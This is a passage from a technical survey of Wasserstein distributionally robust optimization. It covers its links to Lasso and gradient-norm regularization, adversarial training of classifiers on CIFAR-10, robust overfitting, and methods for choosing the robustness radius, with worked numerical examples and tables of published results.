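The term $\operatorname{tr}(SK)$ is the average of $x_i^\top Kx_i=\operatorname{tr}(x_ix_i^\top K)$, which is quadratic in $x_i$ but linear in the matrix $x_ix_i^\top$. If we treat that matrix as the data point and measure the size of a move by the largest change in any entry, a move of size $t$ raises the loss by at most $t\sum_{j,k}|K_{jk}|$. Adding $t\operatorname{sign}(K_{jk})$ to each entry attains this bound. Because the loss is linear in the matrix, the penalty is exact at every order from 1 to infinity.

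For two variables with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, a radius of $\delta=0.1$ gives fitted variances of 1.1 and a fitted covariance of 0.4. When $\delta\geq 0.5$, the fitted covariance is zero and the method treats the variables as independent. Another common version of the method assigns an infinite cost to changes on the diagonal, which leaves the variances at 1 and penalizes only the off-diagonal entries.

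This adversary perturbs products of measurements rather than the measurements themselves, so a perturbed matrix may not equal $xx^\top$ for any possible observation $x$. If the adversary must perturb $x_i$ instead, the loss is quadratic in $x_i$ and the penalty is no longer a sum of absolute entries. The robust interpretation is therefore less natural here than in regression.

### An attacker and sampling error together

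A classifier trained on a finite sample may also face an attacker who alters its inputs. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that protects against both sampling error and such attacks. The paper cites evidence that adversarially trained models overfit badly, and the separable case above shows one way this can happen.

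Their worst case has two stages. An order-1 ball of radius $\delta$ accounts for the difference between the sample and the population, and an attacker then moves each input by up to $\delta_{\text{attack}}$. The attacked logistic loss is still convex with a largest slope of 1, so the order-1 result applies to it directly. With fixed labels, the objective is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\!\big(1+e^{-m_i+\delta_{\text{attack}}\|\beta\|_{*,\text{attack}}}\big)+\delta\|\beta\|_*.$$

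The attack term appears inside the loss, the sampling-error term is added outside it, and each can use its own norm. If both terms equal 0.5 in the example with margins 2 and $-1$, the total loss is $0.951+0.5=1.451$.

Selvi and colleagues give two reasons not to simply train against a stronger attack. Adversarial training does not allow for errors in the labels, and an order-infinity ball typically needs a very large radius before it gives a useful guarantee about the population.

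They also use auxiliary data, such as synthetic records or records from another region. They place a second Wasserstein ball around the auxiliary sample, and the adversary must choose a distribution that lies in both balls. This makes the method less pessimistic, but the exact problem is NP-hard even with one sample in each data set, so they solve a conservative convex approximation. The auxiliary data help only when the main sample is small, because their distribution stays a fixed distance from the population no matter how much of them is collected.

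Selvi and colleagues tested the methods on ten standard classification data sets, with ten random splits of each. In each split, they used 40% of the data for testing, only 15% for training, and the remaining 45% to generate synthetic auxiliary data. The attacker could move each test input by a Euclidean distance of 0.05, and the methods were given this strength in advance. They chose the Wasserstein radii, and the weight that the Wasserstein distance gives to a flipped label, by cross-validation.

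The method that combined both kinds of robustness with auxiliary data had the lowest mean error on every data set. The doubly robust method without auxiliary data came second, adversarial training alone third, and ordinary logistic regression last. The results were similar without an attack and with an attack of 0.2. The comparison between the doubly robust method and adversarial training is more informative about the penalty, because both used the same 15% of the data. It does not completely isolate the outer term, because the doubly robust method also allowed for wrong labels.

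## Kernel methods and neural networks, where the equivalence is approximate

The penalties for linear models are exact because moving an input by a given vector changes the prediction by the same amount wherever the input starts. In a neural network, the change depends on the starting point, and the robust loss has no closed form. For small radii, the robust loss is still close to the ordinary loss plus a penalty, but the penalty applies to the gradient of the loss instead of the coefficients.

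### The gradient-norm penalty

Let $g_i=\|\nabla_x\ell(\beta;x_i,y_i)\|_*$ be the dual norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input of sample $i$. If that sample moves a short distance $t_i$ in the most harmful direction, its loss rises by about $t_ig_i$. The adversary therefore maximizes the average of $t_ig_i$ while keeping the average of $t_i^p$ at or below $\delta^p$. By Hölder's inequality, the best choice is $t_i$ proportional to $g_i^{q-1}$. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, prove that for smooth losses nothing else matters to first order:

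$$\sup_{W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\beta;x_i,y_i)+\delta\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^q\Big)^{1/q}+o(\delta),$$

where $o(\delta)$ is a remainder that shrinks faster than $\delta$.

The moves just described show that the robust loss is at least this large, and the duality formula shows that it is no larger. For $p=2$ and a multiplier $\lambda$, the adversary's net gain from sample $i$ is $g_i^2/(4\lambda)$, as in the earlier example with a constant slope. If $G$ is the root mean square of the $g_i$, minimizing $\lambda\delta^2+G^2/(4\lambda)$ over $\lambda$ gives $\delta G$, the penalty in the formula.

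The order $p$ determines which average of the gradient norms enters the penalty. In adversarial training every sample moves by $\delta$, so it is the ordinary mean. At order 1 it is the maximum, because the adversary spends its whole budget on the steepest sample. In the regression example with absolute residuals of 1, 2 and 3, $\|\beta\|_*=2$ and $\delta=0.5$, the gradient norms of the squared error are $2|r_i|\|\beta\|_*$, or 4, 8 and 12:

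| Order | Average gradient norm | Expansion | Exact robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=\infty$ | 8 (mean) | 8.67 | 9.67 |
| $p=4$ | 8.23 | 8.78 | 9.75 |
| $p=2$ | 8.64 (root mean square) | 8.99 | 9.99 |
| $p=1$ | 12 (maximum) | 10.67 | infinite |

For adversarial training, the remainder is $\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2=1$, a quarter of the penalty. At a radius of 0.05, the remainder is 0.01, and the expansion gives 5.07 when the exact value is 5.08.

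In a linear model, the input gradient is the slope of the loss times $\beta$, so the penalty contains $\|\beta\|_*$ as a factor. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2025) uses this form for generalized linear models, where attacks in the maximum norm give a penalty of $\delta\|\beta\|_1$ times the mean absolute slope. In a neural network, the penalty has no such factor, and it restrains the weights only as far as they affect how steeply the loss changes around the training inputs.

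### How smooth the loss must be and how small the radius

Suppose moving sample $i$ by a distance $t$ changes its gradient by at most $h_it^\kappa$, for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Gao and colleagues require $p\ge\kappa+1$ and bound the remainder by $\delta^{\kappa+1}$ times an average of the $h_i$. When the gradient changes at most in proportion to distance, $\kappa=1$, so $p$ must be at least 2 and the bound is proportional to $\delta^2$. In the example, $h_i=2\|\beta\|_*^2=8$, and the bound for adversarial training is 2, twice the actual remainder. For $p=\infty$, Xie and Huo assume less, only a uniformly continuous gradient whose norm has a finite mean, but their result doesn't guarantee how fast the remainder shrinks.

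At order 1 the expansion is weaker. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) accordingly links order 1 to a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the loss anywhere, and order 2 to a gradient penalty. In logistic regression with margins of 2 and $-1$ and $\delta\|\beta\|_*=0.5$, for example, the steepest slope at a sample is 0.73, so the expansion gives 1.086, while the exact robust loss is 1.220. This gap and the penalty are both proportional to $\delta$, so a smaller radius doesn't make the gap negligible next to the penalty. The gap closes only as the data grow and some samples fall where the loss is steepest.

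Networks with rectified linear units, which output the larger of their input and zero, violate the smoothness condition because their gradient jumps at every kink. Let the loss be $\max(0,10x-1)$ and the sample lie at 0. The gradient at the sample is zero, so the penalty is zero, but an attack of size 0.3 raises the loss to 2. For a fixed network and sample, the expansion still holds if the radius is too small for an attack to move any input to a kink. Large networks have so many kinks that this result is of little use for attacks of practical size.

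The expansion can also overstate the robust loss. With the same two margins and the sigmoid loss, which never exceeds 1, the expansion gives 1.18 at $\delta\|\beta\|_*=5$, while the adversarial training loss is 0.98. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024) argue in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* that training methods that linearize the loss often miss the worst disturbance when the radius is moderate or large.

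### Perturbing the features of a kernel method

Kernel methods are nonlinear in the input but linear in a transformed version of it. A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of their feature vectors $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$, which may have infinitely many entries. The prediction is $f(x)=\langle f,\phi(x)\rangle$, and the norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ corresponds to the length of $\beta$. Kernel ridge regression minimizes the mean squared error plus $\lambda\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2$. It needs only the kernel values between pairs of samples.

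An attack on the input is hard to compute, because $f(x+\Delta)$ can have many local maxima in $\Delta$. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary add a disturbance of norm at most $\delta$ to the feature vector instead. Since the prediction is linear in the features, the closed form from linear regression returns:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i-f(x_i)|+\delta\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\big)^2.$$

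This problem is convex, and the reweighting algorithm for linear models also works here, solving a kernel ridge regression in each round. If the adversary has a separate budget of $\delta$ in the feature space of each of several kernels, the objective contains the sum of the norms, as in the group Lasso.

The closed form is exact for attacks on features and an upper bound for attacks on inputs. Moving an input from $x$ to $x'$ changes the features by $\phi(x')-\phi(x)$, which is a permitted disturbance if its norm is at most $\delta$. The reverse fails, because many nearby feature vectors belong to no input at all. For the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2^2}$, the squared distance between two feature vectors is $2-2k(x,x')$. A feature radius $\delta<\sqrt2$ therefore covers all input moves with

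$$\|\Delta\|_2\le\sqrt{\frac1\gamma\log\frac{2}{2-\delta^2}}.$$

For $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, this is 0.071. The paper's version of this formula has $\delta$ in place of $\delta^2$, which makes the protected region too large at small radii. When $\delta\ge\sqrt2$, the bound covers every input.

The method also keeps the pivotal property. Let $\sigma$ be the noise level and $R$ the norm of the true function. With a Gaussian kernel and $\delta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, Ribeiro and colleagues bound the mean squared error at the training inputs by a multiple of $\sigma R/\sqrt n$. Kernel ridge regression has a bound of the same order if $\lambda$ is proportional to $\sigma/(R\sqrt n)$, but setting that $\lambda$ requires knowing $\sigma/R$. With $\lambda$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, its bound rises to a multiple of $(\sigma^2+R^2)/\sqrt n$. On simulated smooth and non-smooth functions,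 adversarial training at the default radius performed about as well as kernel ridge regression with a cross-validated $\lambda$.

They also attacked the test inputs of the Abalone data set, which records physical measurements and ages of sea snails. The entries are the share of variance explained, and a negative value is worse than predicting the mean:

| Training | No attack | Euclidean attack, 0.1 | Maximum-norm attack, 0.1 |
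|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature attack, default radius | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature attack, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input attack, maximum norm | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The default radius improved robustness without worsening performance on clean data, as a good regularizer should. In the last row, training against input attacks barely improved on ridge regression, which is odd because it should protect against those attacks. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature version is easier to optimize. The size of the training attack, which the paper gives as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another, may also matter. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a solvable training problem helps than that attacking features itself does.

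### Weak attacks understate the robust loss

For a neural network, a search approximates the inner maximum. Any disturbance it finds gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a weak search makes the network look more robust than it is. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without adversarial training, allowing changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5. The classifier labeled 14.8% of the images correctly under projected gradient descent, but only 0.2% under AutoAttack, a suite of different attacks. Gradient masking, in which the gradients near an image give the search no useful direction, may explain part of the gap.

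At finite orders, an attack must also divide a shared budget among images. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) separate the two tasks in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*. For each image, they follow the gradient towards several rival classes until the predicted label changes, then use bisection to find a misclassified point closer to the original. A linear program then divides the budget among these points.

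The tested network was adversarially trained and had 84.6% accuracy on the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. With a radius of 8/255 in the maximum norm and order 2, an earlier distributional attack that moves each image as a whole reduced accuracy to 46.7%. Letting the linear program redistribute the mass, with a wider choice of end points from the same attack, lowered this to 31.4%, and the new search lowered it to 25.2%. The network was the same throughout, so the earlier attack overstated its robust accuracy by at least 21 percentage points.

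The order matters just as much. The strongest attacks left 55.5% at order infinity, 25.2% at order 2 and 12.9% at order 1.

A weak attack also harms training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove for convex losses that, after $H$ gradient steps, the robust loss exceeds its minimum by at most a term proportional to $1/\sqrt H$ plus the average shortfall of the attacks. More training shrinks the first term but not the second. Network losses are not convex, so the bound is only a guide for them.

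### Better attacks during training

Sinha and colleagues avoided the shortfall by fixing a penalty $\lambda$ high enough that the penalized loss has a single peak around each sample. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that this rarely works for neural networks. Known upper bounds on the slope of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, are around a million, and curvature is at least as hard to bound. A penalty high enough to guarantee a single peak keeps the disturbed images so close to the originals that the robust loss is nearly the ordinary loss. At useful penalties, the penalized loss has many peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at one well below the highest.

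Wang and colleagues replace the maximum by a soft version. The adversary spreads each sample's mass over the ball of radius $\delta$ and pays $\eta$ times the divergence of this spread from a uniform one. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the loss of sample $i$ becomes

$$\eta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\ell(\beta;\,x_i+\Delta,\,y_i)/\eta}\big],$$

with $\Delta$ uniform on the ball, so random sampling can replace the search. Suppose that there is one feature, that the loss has a constant slope, and that the worst attack raises it by 1. The soft version raises it by 0.95 for $\eta=0.01$, by 0.16 for $\eta=1$ and by 0.017 for $\eta=10$.

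As $\delta$ and $\eta$ both shrink, their ratio determines the penalty. If $\delta/\eta$ goes to infinity, the penalty is the gradient-norm penalty of adversarial training. If the ratio goes to zero, the penalty is $\delta^2/(2\eta)$ times the variance of $\nabla_x\ell^\top b$ for a random point $b$ in the unit ball, averaged over the samples. For the Euclidean norm this variance is $\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2^2/(d+2)$, a squared penalty like that of ridge regression. Because of the divisor, random perturbations change the loss little when $d$ is large, as with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values. Wang and colleagues report state-of-the-art robustness against various attacks in supervised and reinforcement learning. The expansion describes their method only for small radii, so good results at larger radii do not test it.

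Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues keep the maximum and check whether the attack moves samples farther than necessary. In an example with two features, gradient ascent moves one sample from $(-1,1)$ to $(2.17,1.98)$ and another from $(1,-1)$ to $(-3.96,-2.00)$. Swapping the two destinations leaves the attacked distribution unchanged but cuts the total squared distance from 36.6 to 28.0. With the example's penalty weight of $\lambda=3$, the swap improves the adversary's average objective by 12.9. No such improvement is possible for an optimal attack. The Monge gap is the average squared distance that the best reassignment saves, and the attack falls short of the optimum by at least $\lambda$ times this gap.

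Their first remedy alternates gradient ascent with reassignment, in which each sample in a batch may jump to the best end point that any other sample has found. The second trains another network to produce the attack. The attack is the gradient of a function that is convex by construction, which rules out wasteful crossings. They tested both on CIFAR-10, again with Euclidean attacks of length 0.5:

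| Training | Clean accuracy | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 90.1% | 53.4% | 50.3% |
| Fixed price, gradient ascent | 90.1% | 52.4% | 48.9% |
| Fixed price, reassignment | 91.4% | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| Fixed price, convex network | 91.4% | 58.1% | 57.7% |

The methods in the last three rows have the same objective but use different attacks, and accuracy under AutoAttack rises by almost nine points. In the last row, accuracy differs little between the two attacks, which makes gradient masking less likely, although AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Training with the convex network took about six times as long as adversarial training.

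The Monge gap explains only part of the gain. One competing method had a gap seven times that of plain gradient ascent, yet was slightly more accurate than plain gradient ascent under AutoAttack, at 50.4%. Robustness to attacks also did not carry over to every change in the data. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set of similar photographs, ordinary training reached 87.1% accuracy and the convex network 82.6%. On images with artificial noise, blur and weather effects, the convex network did slightly better, with 82.8% against 81.9%. A Wasserstein ball protects against the shifts it contains, and natural shifts need not be among the worst of these.

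### Robust overfitting

If adversarial training were enough regularization, longer training should not hurt. In practice, accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls while the training loss keeps improving. This is robust overfitting, and it typically begins soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that Wasserstein DRO suffers from it too. They trained an 18-layer network for 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, with three random seeds and attacks of 8/255 in the maximum norm:

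| Training | Clean accuracy | Best accuracy under attack | Final accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| Wasserstein DRO, order 1 | 83.9% | 53.2% | 46.6% |
| Order 1 with statistical correction | 83.3% | 52.0% | 48.6% |

Both uncorrected methods lost about seven points after their peak. This may be because the gradient-norm penalty depends on the loss only at the training inputs, and a flexible network can make the loss low and flat there without making it low and flat at new inputs. A linear model has less freedom to do this because its coefficients determine the gradient everywhere.

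The correction lets the adversary reweight the images after moving them within the Wasserstein budget, so that the hardest attacked images count for more. The reweighting is limited by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The moves represent the attack, and the reweighting represents finite-sample error. The correction cut the loss after the peak to 3.4 points. Under AutoAttack, the corrected method reached 44.1%, compared with 41.6% for adversarial training. Doubling the default reweighting limit lowered clean accuracy to 80.4%.

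The results also support simply stopping an uncorrected method early, since both reach a higher peak accuracy under this attack than the corrected method does. The table reports test-set accuracy, however, so choosing when to stop would require separate held-out data.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the corrected training loss bounds the loss under attack on new data. The proof covers the data space with small balls and requires the product of $n$ and the reweighting limit to exceed the number of balls. They argue that images vary along far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But halving each of 26 dimensions already gives 67 million cells, and the product in their experiments is 5,000, so this theorem can't explain the improvement in their experiments.

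### Robust loss and robust accuracy

All these methods minimize a loss such as cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, but the evaluations count errors. A classifier that is always wrong can have a lower loss than one that is always right. Suppose that all images show the same one of ten classes. A classifier that assigns slightly more than 10% to the correct class and slightly less to each other class, whatever the input, is always right and has a loss of about 2.30. A second classifier that always assigns slightly less than 50% to the correct class and slightly more to a single rival is always wrong, but its loss is about 0.69. Since neither output depends on the input, no attack changes these losses, and the second classifier has the lower DRO objective at every order and radius.

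Le and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For many common losses, including the cross-entropy, logistic and hinge losses, they construct data sets on which a classifier with nearly 100% robust error has a lower robust loss than one with no robust error. They also show that a loss always ranks classifiers by robust error only if it is a positive multiple of the error count plus a constant for each label. Solving the DRO problem exactly would not remove this mismatch.

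The constructions allow arbitrary classifiers and data, so they do not show how often trained networks behave this way. On the CIFAR-10 test set, Le and colleagues compared a reference network with eight others. One of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher robust cross-entropy than the reference at orders 1, 2 and infinity. Selecting single images produced more extreme reversals. In the test-set comparison, robust accuracy and robust cross-entropy both come from attacks that search a limited set of points, so the two networks could still rank differently on the true robust losses.

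## Choosing the radius

The radius $\delta$ can describe how much an attacker can change an input, or how far a random sample lies from the population it came from. More data bring the sample closer to the population but do not weaken the attacker, so the two purposes need different radii.

### Threats and sampling error

If the radius describes a threat, its value comes from knowledge of that threat, such as how much a pixel can change before people notice, and should stay the same as $n$ grows. The fitted coefficients then converge to values that differ from the true ones.

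Suppose that there is one standard normal feature, that its true coefficient is 1, and that the noise is standard normal too. The residual of a coefficient $\beta$ then has variance $s^2=1+(1-\beta)^2$ and mean absolute value $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,s$. With unlimited data, the adversarial loss is

$$s^2+2\delta|\beta|\sqrt{2/\pi}\;s+\delta^2\beta^2.$$

For $\delta=0.1$, the minimum is at $\beta\approx0.917$. The square-root Lasso with the same radius converges to 0.899.

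Under an attack of size 0.1, $\beta=0.917$ minimizes the expected loss, lowering it to 1.162 from 1.170 at $\beta=1$. But it is a poor estimate of the true coefficient, because the shrinkage of 0.083 is more than eight times the standard error of least squares with 10,000 samples, which is 0.01.

The opposite mistake is to use a radius meant for sampling error to defend against an attacker. A radius of $2/\sqrt n$ is 0.2 with 100 samples, which is more than an attack of size 0.1 requires. With 10,000 samples it is only 0.02, so the model trains against an attack a fifth the size of the real one, and adding more data widens the gap.

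Someone who faces both problems can use two radii, as Selvi and colleagues do for logistic regression. With a single radius, the size of the attack is only a starting point, because Ribeiro and colleagues found that the training radius with the lowest error under attack was not always the radius of the attack.

### Covering the whole distribution

The most direct way to allow for sampling error is to make the ball large enough to contain the population distribution. The robust loss is then at least as large as the true expected loss for every $\beta$. Early work on distributionally robust logistic regression used this approach. But with more than a few features, the necessary radius shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$.

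Suppose that the inputs are uniform on a $d$-dimensional unit cube and distance is measured in the maximum norm. The points within distance $r$ of a sample form a cube with sides of length $2r$, so at most a fraction $n(2r)^d$ of the population lies within $r$ of any of the $n$ samples. When $r=\frac12(2n)^{-1/d}$, this bound is one half, so at least half of the population is further than $r$ from every sample. Transforming the sample distribution into the population distribution therefore requires moving at least half of the mass further than $r$.

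For 442 patients and ten features, $r$ is 0.25, a quarter of each feature's range. Halving $r$ would take $2^{10}$ times as many patients, about 450,000.

If outputs can't move, the Wasserstein ball may be unable to contain the population distribution. Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, prove that every distribution in such a ball has the same outputs as the sample, in the same proportions. A population with continuous outputs is therefore outside the ball at every radius. This is true of the ball behind the square-root Lasso, so containing the population can't be the reason that estimator performs well.

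### The robust Wasserstein profile function

Blanchet and colleagues ask for less. The ball need not contain the population distribution, only some distribution under which the true coefficients $\beta^*$ would be optimal. For a convex loss, $\beta$ is optimal under $Q$ when the expected gradient is zero. The robust Wasserstein profile function is the smallest transport cost at which this happens:

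$$R_n(\beta)=\inf_Q\Big\{W_p(Q,\hat P_n)^p\;:\;\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\nabla_\beta\,\ell(\beta;x,y)\big]=0\Big\}.$$

In linear regression, the condition is $\mathbb{E}_Q[(y-x^\top\beta)x]=0$, which means that the residual is uncorrelated with every feature if the features have mean zero. The least-squares estimate satisfies this condition on the observed data, so its profile function $R_n$ is zero. For any other $\beta$, $R_n(\beta)$ measures how much the data would have to move for $\beta$ to become the least-squares fit.

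The radius $\delta$ is the smallest value for which $R_n(\beta^*)\le\delta^p$ with a chosen probability. If that probability is 95%, $\delta$ is the 95% quantile of $R_n(\beta^*)^{1/p}$. Blanchet and colleagues also prove that the minimum over $\beta$ and the supremum over $Q$ can be swapped without changing the result, at least for the square-root Lasso and penalized logistic regression, so the DRO estimate is optimal under some distribution in the ball. With 95% probability, the estimate and the true coefficients therefore belong to the same set of plausible coefficients, whose shape the next section describes.

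The definition involves a search over all distributions, but a dual formula again reduces it to one search around each sample:

$$R_n(\beta)=\sup_{\zeta}\Big\{-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_z\big[\zeta^\top\nabla_\beta\,\ell(\beta;z)-\|z-z_i\|^p\big]\Big\}.$$

The vector $\zeta$ has one entry for each coefficient, which weights the corresponding component of the gradient. The formula holds if zero lies in the interior of the convex hull of all possible gradients, so that the gradients average to zero over some mixture of data points.

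Estimating a mean shows what the formula does. Let the data be numbers $w_1,\dots,w_n$ with average $\bar w$, and let $\theta$ be a candidate for the mean. The condition on $Q$ is $\mathbb{E}_Q[w-\theta]=0$. For $p=2$, the search around sample $i$ gives

$$\sup_u\big[\zeta(u-\theta)-(u-w_i)^2\big]=\zeta(w_i-\theta)+\frac{\zeta^2}{4},$$

and maximizing $-\zeta(\bar w-\theta)-\zeta^2/4$ over $\zeta$ gives $R_n(\theta)=(\bar w-\theta)^2$. The cheapest way to change the mean is to move every number by the same amount. For every finite order, the required radius is $|\bar w-\theta|$.

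By the central limit theorem, the sample mean $\bar w$ is within $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ of the true mean $\theta^*$ with a probability of about 95%, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the data. If we use this distance as the radius, the plausible means are $\bar w\pm1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, the usual 95% confidence interval. For 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 2, the radius is 0.39.

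The same example shows why the rate no longer depends on $d$. For a vector of means, the required radius is the norm of the error in the sample mean. This error has $d$ entries, each of order $1/\sqrt n$. More features make the radius larger, but for fixed $d$ it still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ because the adversary has to match only $d$ numbers rather than a whole distribution.

Blanchet and colleagues modelled the profile function on Art Owen's empirical likelihood, which makes a parameter optimal by reweighting the samples instead of moving them. Empirical likelihood has a simpler limit, usually a chi-square distribution with nothing left to estimate, while the limit of the profile function usually contains unknown quantities.

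### The limit law for linear regression

Suppose that $y_i=x_i^\top\beta^*+e_i$, where the noise $e_i$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ and is independent of the inputs. The average of $e_ix_i$ would be zero in the population, but in a sample it is about $\sigma Z/\sqrt n$, where $Z$ is normal with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$. The adversary has to cancel this imbalance. Moving an input by a small $\Delta$ changes $(y-x^\top\beta^*)x$ by about $e\Delta-(\Delta^\top\beta^*)x$. For order 2 and fixed outputs, Blanchet and colleagues derive the limit

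$$nR_n(\beta^*)\;\Rightarrow\;\max_{\xi}\Big\{2\sigma\,\xi^\top Z-\mathbb{E}\big\|e\,\xi-(\xi^\top x)\beta^*\big\|_*^2\Big\},$$

where the arrow means convergence in distribution. The linear term contains the imbalance, and the quadratic term measures how effectively small moves can correct it.

With a single standard normal feature, the maximum is $Z^2\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\beta^{*2})$. For $\beta^*=\sigma=1$ this is $Z^2/2$, so the 95% radius is $1.96/\sqrt{2n}\approx1.39/\sqrt n$. A stronger signal makes the radius smaller because moving an input then changes the residual as well as the feature.

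In practice $\beta^*$ and $\sigma$ are unknown, so Blanchet and colleagues also prove an upper bound that holds for all their values:

$$nR_n(\beta^*)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\sigma^2}{\operatorname{Var}|e|}\,\|Z\|^2.$$

The norm here measures moves of the input, and for the square-root Lasso it is the maximum norm. The ratio in front depends only on the shape of the noise distribution, not its scale. For normal noise, $\mathbb{E}|e|=\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the ratio is $1/(1-2/\pi)=\pi/(\pi-2)\approx2.75$. Since $R_n$ is a squared distance, the radius contains the square root of this number, about 1.66. The corresponding factor is 1.41 for double-exponential noise and 2 for uniform noise.

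For the square-root Lasso with normal noise, the procedure is:

1. Estimate $\Sigma$ by the average of $x_ix_i^\top$.
2. Draw many normal vectors $Z$ with this covariance matrix and record the largest absolute entry of each.
3. Take the 95% quantile of these numbers, multiply it by 1.66 and divide by $\sqrt n$.
4. Fit the square-root Lasso once, with the result as $\lambda=\delta$.

No step requires the noise level or the outputs, but the resulting radius is larger than necessary. In the example with one feature and 10,000 samples, the exact limit gives a radius of 0.014 and the bound gives 0.033. Ignoring sampling error, the fitted coefficient is 0.986 with the exact radius and 0.967 with the bound.

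Blanchet and colleagues suggest a less conservative alternative that inserts a consistent estimate of $\beta^*$ into the exact limit. They left it to later work to show that the resulting estimator predicts better. The exact limit also contains $\sigma$, so this alternative requires estimating the noise level, which the more conservative choice avoids.

For logistic regression at order 1, the recipe is similar but has no factor for the shape of the noise. If the inputs have a positive density everywhere, a radius equal to the 95% quantile of $\|Z\|$ divided by $\sqrt n$ is large enough. Half this radius would also be large enough, because the recipe allows for a loss gradient whose second moment given the input $x$ is $xx^\top$, while the actual second moment is at most $xx^\top/4$. It equals $\pi_x(1-\pi_x)xx^\top$, where $\pi_x$ is the probability that the true model assigns to the label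 $+1$.

### A formula for many features

For the square-root Lasso, a formula can replace the simulation even when $d$ exceeds $n$. Scale each feature so that its mean square is 1. Given the inputs, each entry of $\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i x_ie_i/\sigma$ is then a standard normal variable if the noise is normal. The chance that any of $d$ such entries exceeds $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2d)$ in absolute value is at most $\alpha$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. The radius is therefore

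$$\delta=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{\pi-2}}\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2d)}{\sqrt n}.$$

The quantile grows like $\sqrt{2\log d}$, so the radius is of order $\sqrt{\log d/n}$. The guarantee is asymptotic and requires $\log d$ to grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. If the noise is not normal, Blanchet and colleagues require bounded higher moments of the features and a stricter limit on $d$.

The paper itself prints $\pi/(\pi-2)$ without the square root, both in its introduction and in its section on many features. Its theorems bound $nR_n(\beta^*)$ by $\pi/(\pi-2)$ times a squared norm, and taking the root of both sides gives the smaller constant. The printed formula is still a valid upper bound, but it makes the penalty 66% larger than the proof requires. With $\alpha=0.05$, the difference is:

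| Samples | Features | $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2d)$ | $\delta$ with the root | $\delta$ as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 600 | 3.93 | 0.065 | 0.108 |
| 350 | 600 | 3.93 | 0.349 | 0.579 |
| 142 | 64 | 3.36 | 0.468 | 0.776 |

For standardized data, the square-root Lasso sets every coefficient to zero once the radius reaches the largest absolute correlation between a feature and the output. In the last row, the printed constant would do this unless a single feature explained 60% of the output's variance, while the constant with the root lowers that threshold to 22%.

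Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang's original rule for the square-root Lasso has the same form without the factor of 1.66. Blanchet and colleagues take the agreement as support for their method, because the two rules were derived differently. Their radius is larger, so the known error bounds for the square-root Lasso still apply.

### Comparison with cross-validation

Blanchet and colleagues compared the profile method, at a 95% confidence level, with cross-validation and ordinary least squares. In their simulation, the output was $3x_1+2x_2+1.5x_4$ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 10, and all the other features were irrelevant. A perfect model would have a test error of 100, and a model without features about 124. These are the average test errors over 100 repetitions with 300 features:

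| Samples | Profile method | Cross-validation | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 122.6 | 117.3 | 702.7 |
| 700 | 118.0 | 115.5 | 178.4 |
| 3,500 | 108.4 | 113.8 | 114.8 |
| 10,000 | 106.0 | 112.8 | 107.7 |

With 350 samples, the profile method was hardly better than using no features, which is consistent with a radius almost large enough to set every coefficient to zero. Cross-validation did better than the profile method in small samples and worse in large ones. Its result for 10,000 samples is suspicious, because a search that included very small penalties should have come close to least squares. The profile method may have done better there because of the range of penalties that cross-validation tried.

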